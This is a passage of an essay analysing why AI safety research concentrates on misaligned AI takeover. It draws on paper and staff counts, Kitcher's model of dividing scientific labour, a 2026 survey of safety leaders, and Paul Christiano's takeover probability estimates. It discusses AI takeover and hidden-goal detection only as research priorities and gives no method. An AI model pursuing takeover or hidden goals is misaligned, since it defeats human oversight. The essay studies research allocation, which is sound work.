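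McAleese's staff total grew about 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025, while the cumulative number of safety papers at conferences has grown about twentyfold since the end of 2022.

| Newcomers who take their mentors' topics | Takeover's share after 2.75-fold growth | Takeover's share after twentyfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Half | 74% | 59% |
| None | 65% | 52% |

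The starting share and the even split are invented, but the difference between the columns does not depend much on them. An imbalance among staff would last for years even if no newcomer followed a mentor, because more than a third of today's staff were already in the field at the start. An imbalance among papers would mostly disappear unless nearly every newcomer copied earlier researchers.

Under the strict mapping, takeover accounts for 60% of the papers and 89% of the staff with a single scenario. This difference is not good evidence for the model, because takeover did not start with as large a lead in conference papers. The largest area in the early years was adversarial robustness, which the strict mapping counts as misuse.

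### Whether newcomers choose different topics

Most new safety papers come from people outside the older community. In 2019, five of the nine conference safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, but by 2026 fewer than one in six did. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a broader definition of safety, ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of safety papers, with Tsinghua University fifth. Many researchers there have never held a MATS fellowship or a grant from Coefficient Giving. If mentors and funders in the older community cause the concentration, these newcomers should spread their work more widely.

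The published results do not compare the topics of papers with and without a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, but the totals limit how much they can differ. About 1,700 papers have no confirmed link. Even if this group included all 45 papers on multi-agent safety, those would make up less than 3% of it. Under the strict mapping, only 136 papers in the whole collection fall outside takeover and misuse, so at least 92% of the group's papers are on one of those two scenarios.

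The newcomers might still do more research on misuse than on takeover. If every paper with a confirmed link was about takeover, takeover would account for as little as 47% of the newcomers' work, and almost all the rest would be research on jailbreaks and other attacks. At the other extreme, takeover's share could be over 80%. In either case, little of their work is on war, gradual loss of control or AI-enabled human takeover.

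This counts against the idea that the older community's mentors and grants are the main cause, at least for conference papers. The newcomers may have picked up its topics by reading its research, which would be a less direct form of path dependence. But their own training is probably at least as important. An academic who has spent years making image classifiers harder to fool can easily move to jailbreaks, and one who has analysed language models can move to interpretability. Moving to nuclear strategy or taxation would be much harder for a machine-learning researcher, regardless of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote.

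The comparison also has a built-in bias. The model that sorted the papers used a definition of AI safety centred on advanced systems and misalignment, so it would probably have put a paper about AI's effect on democracy under ethics or left it out. Political scientists and economists who study such questions also rarely submit to machine-learning conferences. Newcomers could therefore be working on gradual loss of control or power concentration without appearing in these counts.

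## Explanation by inconsistency: whether researchers act against their own estimates

The remaining explanation is that researchers concentrate on misaligned takeover even though they believe other work would be better. A researcher is inconsistent in this sense only if they want to reduce the total risk but don't do the work that would reduce it most, given their own probabilities, tractability estimates and skills. Someone who picks a topic because it pays well or is enjoyable may do less good than they could, but they are not contradicting themselves.

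We can apply this test by multiplying three numbers for each scenario: its probability, the share of its risk that an extra year of typical work would remove, and the researcher's productivity compared with a typical researcher's. The numbers below are invented.

| | Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled human takeover | AI-exacerbated war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of the risk that a typical year of work removes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
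| Researcher's relative productivity | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total risk removed (percentage points) | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |

This researcher thinks war is about half as likely as misaligned takeover and more tractable, but would achieve only a tenth as much by working on it. Working on human takeover would achieve a third more than working on misaligned takeover, but all of these inputs are guesses, so staying would be a small mistake at most. If the researcher were as productive at auditing models for secret loyalties as at their current work, switching to that would achieve more than three times as much, and they would need another reason to stay.

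A researcher can also say that the field needs more arms-control specialists without becoming one. That opinion about the field conflicts with the researcher's own choice of work only if they would be good at arms control.

### Why averages cannot settle the question

The 2020 survey and the counts of papers and staff mostly cover different people. The survey had 75 respondents, equivalent to about 7% of the roughly 1,100 staff in the field in 2025. Even if every respondent's work had matched their own estimates, the counts would look much the same.

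Individual answers also varied widely, and the published results do not show which scenario each respondent worked on.

### How sensible choices can divide a field badly

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether scientists who each choose sensibly could still divide their work badly. In one example, chemists can look for the structure of an important molecule by studying X-ray images or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

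Kitcher supposed that a method with n researchers has a chance of success of

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. This is the same exponential pattern that Koopman used for searches at sea. Suppose there are 100 researchers, p is 60% for the first method and 30% for the second, k is 0.05 for both, and at most one method can work.

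| How researchers choose | On first method | On second method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| Best division for the group | 57 | 43 | 83% |

In the second row, everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize. A researcher on the crowded method therefore has a reason to move to the other one, where fewer people would be competing for it. Although these researchers care only about the prize, they divide themselves between the methods almost as well as possible, and much better than the researchers in the first row, who want the answer and follow the evidence.

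AI safety researchers could crowd into one scenario without any of them being inconsistent. If each chose the scenario that seemed most promising to work on, ignoring how many others had chosen it, they could all end up on misaligned takeover. They could account for crowding in their tractability estimates, but they would need to know roughly what everyone else was doing. Before writing a post on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, Chi Nguyen found that some researchers don't know this.

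Conversely, a person who chooses badly can help the group. Kitcher gives the example of Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning for longer than was probably reasonable, but chemistry benefited from having a few people give the theory every chance to succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, a small minority of geologists kept working on continental drift despite apparently rigorous proofs that the forces it required were impossibly large. So even if some safety researchers do act against their own estimates, the field's effort is not necessarily divided worse as a result.

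Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of people. Suppose that each of the two methods reaches its full potential with 40 researchers, that the first few researchers on a method make little progress, and that all 100 researchers are on the first method. Each has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. Anyone who switched alone would have only about a 0.06% chance. But if 20 switched together, each would have a 0.75% chance, and the group's chance of finding the answer would rise from 60% to 75%. Kitcher's solution is to have laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once.

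In work on gradual disempowerment, each added researcher might at first achieve more than the last, because a lone researcher has few people to work with, no established methods and hardly anyone to review the results. If so, each person could reasonably stay away even though a funder or laboratory head could do a lot of good by moving twenty people. It would also weaken the usual argument for working on neglected problems, which assumes that the first few researchers achieve the most. Nobody has measured whether returns in AI safety rise at first.

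Prizes also have to reward the right thing. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that giving the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first helps to allocate researchers efficiently among projects when a second success would add little. Some safety research doesn't fit that condition well, because a second, independent way to detect hidden goals could be very useful. It is also hard to reward safety researchers for preventing disasters, since nobody can identify who prevented a war that never happened. Credit goes to papers instead, and a paper on a popular topic has more potential readers. This could draw researchers towards crowded topics, the opposite of what the prize does in Kitcher's example.

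Kitcher's model also assumes that researchers know each method's prospects. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, instead simulated scientists who learn an approach's value only by trying it or watching others. Followers, who were drawn to what others had already found, did worse than scientists who ignored each other. Scientists who avoided approaches that others had tried did far better than both groups, and their presence made followers more productive. Fellows who take up their mentors' topics resemble the followers, though a simulation can't show how much this harms a real field.

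### What safety leaders said in 2026

The closest thing to a direct test is a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%.

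The organisers did not ask respondents to divide this probability among scenarios. They asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Work on improving the future beyond mere survival averaged +0.51, and misaligned takeover averaged −0.14.

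This question is more useful than a list of probabilities because a sensible answer already accounts for tractability and how much work others are doing. Some respondents clearly reasoned this way. One thought AI-enabled bioterrorism needed less of the community's attention because national-security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas authoritarian rule might well come from those agencies. Another mainly favoured the problems that seemed most neglected.

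The average for misaligned takeover combines two groups with opposing views. Respondents who thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on this scenario, and those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards less. That makes sense if people who expect AGI sooner worry most about the danger they expect first, while the others expect the field to have time to make progress. It also suggests that people's views on where effort should go depend on their other beliefs.

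Respondents could also choose, from a list of 14, up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. The top fields were advocacy, policy and governance, persuading companies, and US-China relations.

Many leaders of a field that mostly does technical work on takeover and misuse seem to think its next resources should go elsewhere. But their answers were about what the community should do, and the organisers did not publish them alongside how each respondent spent their time. A respondent who runs an interpretability team might want more work on human takeover but still be much better at interpretability, especially since switching is hard. Leaders can also act on their views by hiring or making grants, and the effects would take time to appear. The staff count dates from 2025, so it can't show whether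 they did.

The survey drew several objections. One critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' reading list also included memos in which prominent people in that circle argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic considered it an echo chamber to poll attendees after they had read these memos and then present the results as what leaders think.

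One of the organisers accepted that the attendees were a selected group, and that some had answered after seeing the memos and an agenda with talks on human takeover, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent. Memos on the risks from aligned AI were popular, while some that the organisers had highlighted from the start got fewer votes. Many people had probably thought about the questions beforehand. The organiser also thought many had probably completed the survey before engaging with the memos, but lacked full data on this.

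Another commenter said a representative survey should include five groups: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who work on multi-agent and political problems, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The underrepresented groups might have given quite different answers. Campaigners for a pause, for instance, might regard misaligned takeover as the main danger but want little additional technical research on it.

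The critic's last objection was that the question about the margin is ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more work on one problem means less on another. If 30 people of the first kind gave misaligned takeover +1 and 29 of the second kind gave it −1, the average would be close to zero even though nobody thought the current amount was right. This makes the −0.14 average for misaligned takeover hard to interpret. The +0.78 average for human takeover is more informative, because it would require high scores from both kinds of respondents.

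### Paul Christiano's estimates

Christiano has published enough estimates for us to test whether his work is consistent with them. In 2023, while working on alignment, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He included this in a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
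|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but more capable AI that they build does | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Takeover makes up slightly less than half of the total. If a year of Christiano's work could remove the same proportion of any of these risks, he should still have spent the whole year on the largest one. Even if the field should divide its effort among the risks, each researcher need not divide his time the same way.

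Alignment was the better choice for Christiano if the share of the 22% takeover risk it would remove was at least 68% (15 ÷ 22) of the share that other work would remove from the 15% risk in the last category. If alignment could affect only the 15% takeover risk from AI systems that humans build, it had to remove at least as large a share as the other work. Christiano had led alignment at OpenAI and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He was almost certainly better at alignment than at preventing wars or dystopias, so his probabilities are no reason to call him inconsistent.

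Christiano did not explain in that list why he had chosen alignment. One reader was surprised that he thought humanity "going crazy" after the arrival of AI was about as likely as a takeover, and suggested that such a neglected risk could be a great opportunity if anyone found a tractable way to reduce it. Another reply was that this risk would probably be much harder to influence because it would arise later, when the world already had an enormous amount of superhuman AI labour. Disagreements like this about tractability matter much more to his choice of work than a difference of a few percentage points in probability.

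He also estimated that the chance of a takeover by AI systems built by humans would be about 50%, rather than 15%, if nobody tried to avoid it, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea. But we can't credit the 35-point difference to alignment researchers, because he thought companies might solve much of the problem simply to make good products. When a reader asked how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit, he replied that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. So the benefit of his own work could have been much smaller than 35 points.

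His more recent estimates are about how soon a takeover might happen. The September figures come from *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports his November lecture in Toronto, and the last figure is from the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within a year | 4% |
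| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development is as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than 1% |

In the lecture, Christiano called the risk of takeover within three years "high" even with realistic attempts to slow development. His one-year estimate more than doubled in about ten weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his view partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Some of the change may also be noise. Christiano had warned in September that his numbers conveyed roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he had no model that produced precise or stable estimates.

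A higher estimated probability of AI takeover strengthens the case for researching it, but we can't tell by how much, because these estimates don't cover war, misuse or the other scenarios.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, argues that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warnings, and asks why researchers who believe them don't spend all their time tearing out the wires. Under the strict test, Christiano is inconsistent only if he believes that leaving would reduce the risk more than staying. He wrote that he had joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He has since argued in public that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from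 theft. He may be wrong about how much influence he has, but he would still be acting on his own estimate.

### Whether stated probabilities guide decisions

The inconsistency explanation assumes that people really believe the numbers they give in surveys. Christiano suggested treating his 2023 figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He thought the numbers added little to a few simpler claims: that a takeover could really happen, that the world would be changing very fast by then, and that humanity is fairly robust against extinction but less so against takeover.

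Another safety researcher replied with a similar estimate for takeover, 24%, and gave a 33% chance that events would not fit any of the categories. This researcher thought the agreement mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are, and usually did not bother producing them.

With numbers this rough, only a large discrepancy would be evidence of inconsistency. If Christiano's 22% for takeover and 15% for the last category could each be wrong by a factor of two, takeover might be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.9 times as likely as the last category. To be confident that his choice to work on alignment contradicted his beliefs, we would need to know that he thought work on the last category was about six times as effective.

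Some people who answer surveys may have no stable probability. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. A critic of the field found these answers hard to reconcile with its lack of alarm. One response was that many of these researchers distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence, so they don't seriously consider extinction, and the number they give in a survey is weak evidence of what they believe. Only about 17% of those invited answered, so those who did may also have been unusually worried.

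This doubt applies less to safety researchers, many of whom chose their careers because of the danger. But they may firmly believe that takeover is a serious risk and have only a vague idea of how it compares with war. The 2020 respondents reported low certainty in their answers. In the 2026 survey, respondents interpreted "permanent human disempowerment" differently, and some excluded futures in which human values still had a major influence.

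A researcher might therefore use probability mainly to exclude far-fetched scenarios, then choose among the rest based on where their work would be most useful. This can be sensible, because the five named scenarios in the 2020 survey had mean probabilities between 15% and 18%, whereas a machine-learning researcher could easily be ten times as productive on one scenario as on another. Researchers should rarely choose what to work on based on such small differences in probability.

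Researchers could still act against their own estimates for ordinary psychological reasons. The same critic of machine learning suggested that researchers tend to treat extinction as abstract, and that each waits for someone else to show alarm first. Safety researchers are probably less prone to this with AI takeover, because their colleagues discuss it constantly. They may be more prone to it with human takeover or gradual disempowerment, where someone who agrees that the danger is serious might still wait for others to start working on it.

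### A study that could test consistency

To find out how common inconsistency is, a study would have to ask the same people about their beliefs and their work.

| What to ask each researcher | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The probability of each scenario, with the work they expect and without it | Shows whether a low figure means that the scenario is implausible or that others will prevent it |
| How much of each risk an extra year of typical work would remove, including risks it was not aimed at | Measures tractability and leverage |
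| How productive they would be on each scenario, now and after a year of retraining | Accounts for skills and switching costs |
| How many people they think work on each scenario | Reveals mistakes about crowding |
| How they divided their working time over the past year | Shows what they actually did |
| Which other jobs or grants they could realistically get | Separates a lack of opportunity from a choice |

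The investigators could then calculate, for each respondent, how much more risk the best available option would remove than the respondent's current work does. They could repeat the questions a month later to see how much the answers vary by chance, and count someone as inconsistent only if the difference in risk removed was clearly larger than that variation. If 20% of researchers were inconsistent, estimating that share to within five percentage points would require about 250 respondents, or about 200 if they were drawn at random from a field of 1,100.

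The results could also help distinguish the other explanations. If people who work on takeover consistently rated it as more tractable, or expected their work to help more with other risks, that would support the tractability or leverage explanation. If they wanted to work on another scenario but could not find a job or grant to do so, path dependence would look more important. If they badly underestimated how crowded their own topic was, the problem would resemble that of Kitcher's chemists, and regularly publishing counts of who works on what might do more good than urging people to follow their beliefs.

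The hardest problem is that people may adjust their estimates to justify what they already do. An interpretability researcher, for example, has a motive to think interpretability is tractable. The study could partly address this by surveying people when they apply for fellowships, before they have a topic to defend, and again after a year of work. If their probabilities and tractability estimates had shifted in favour of their mentors' topics, the later answers would make them look more consistent than they were when they chose. Some of that shift could be real learning, so the study would also need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.
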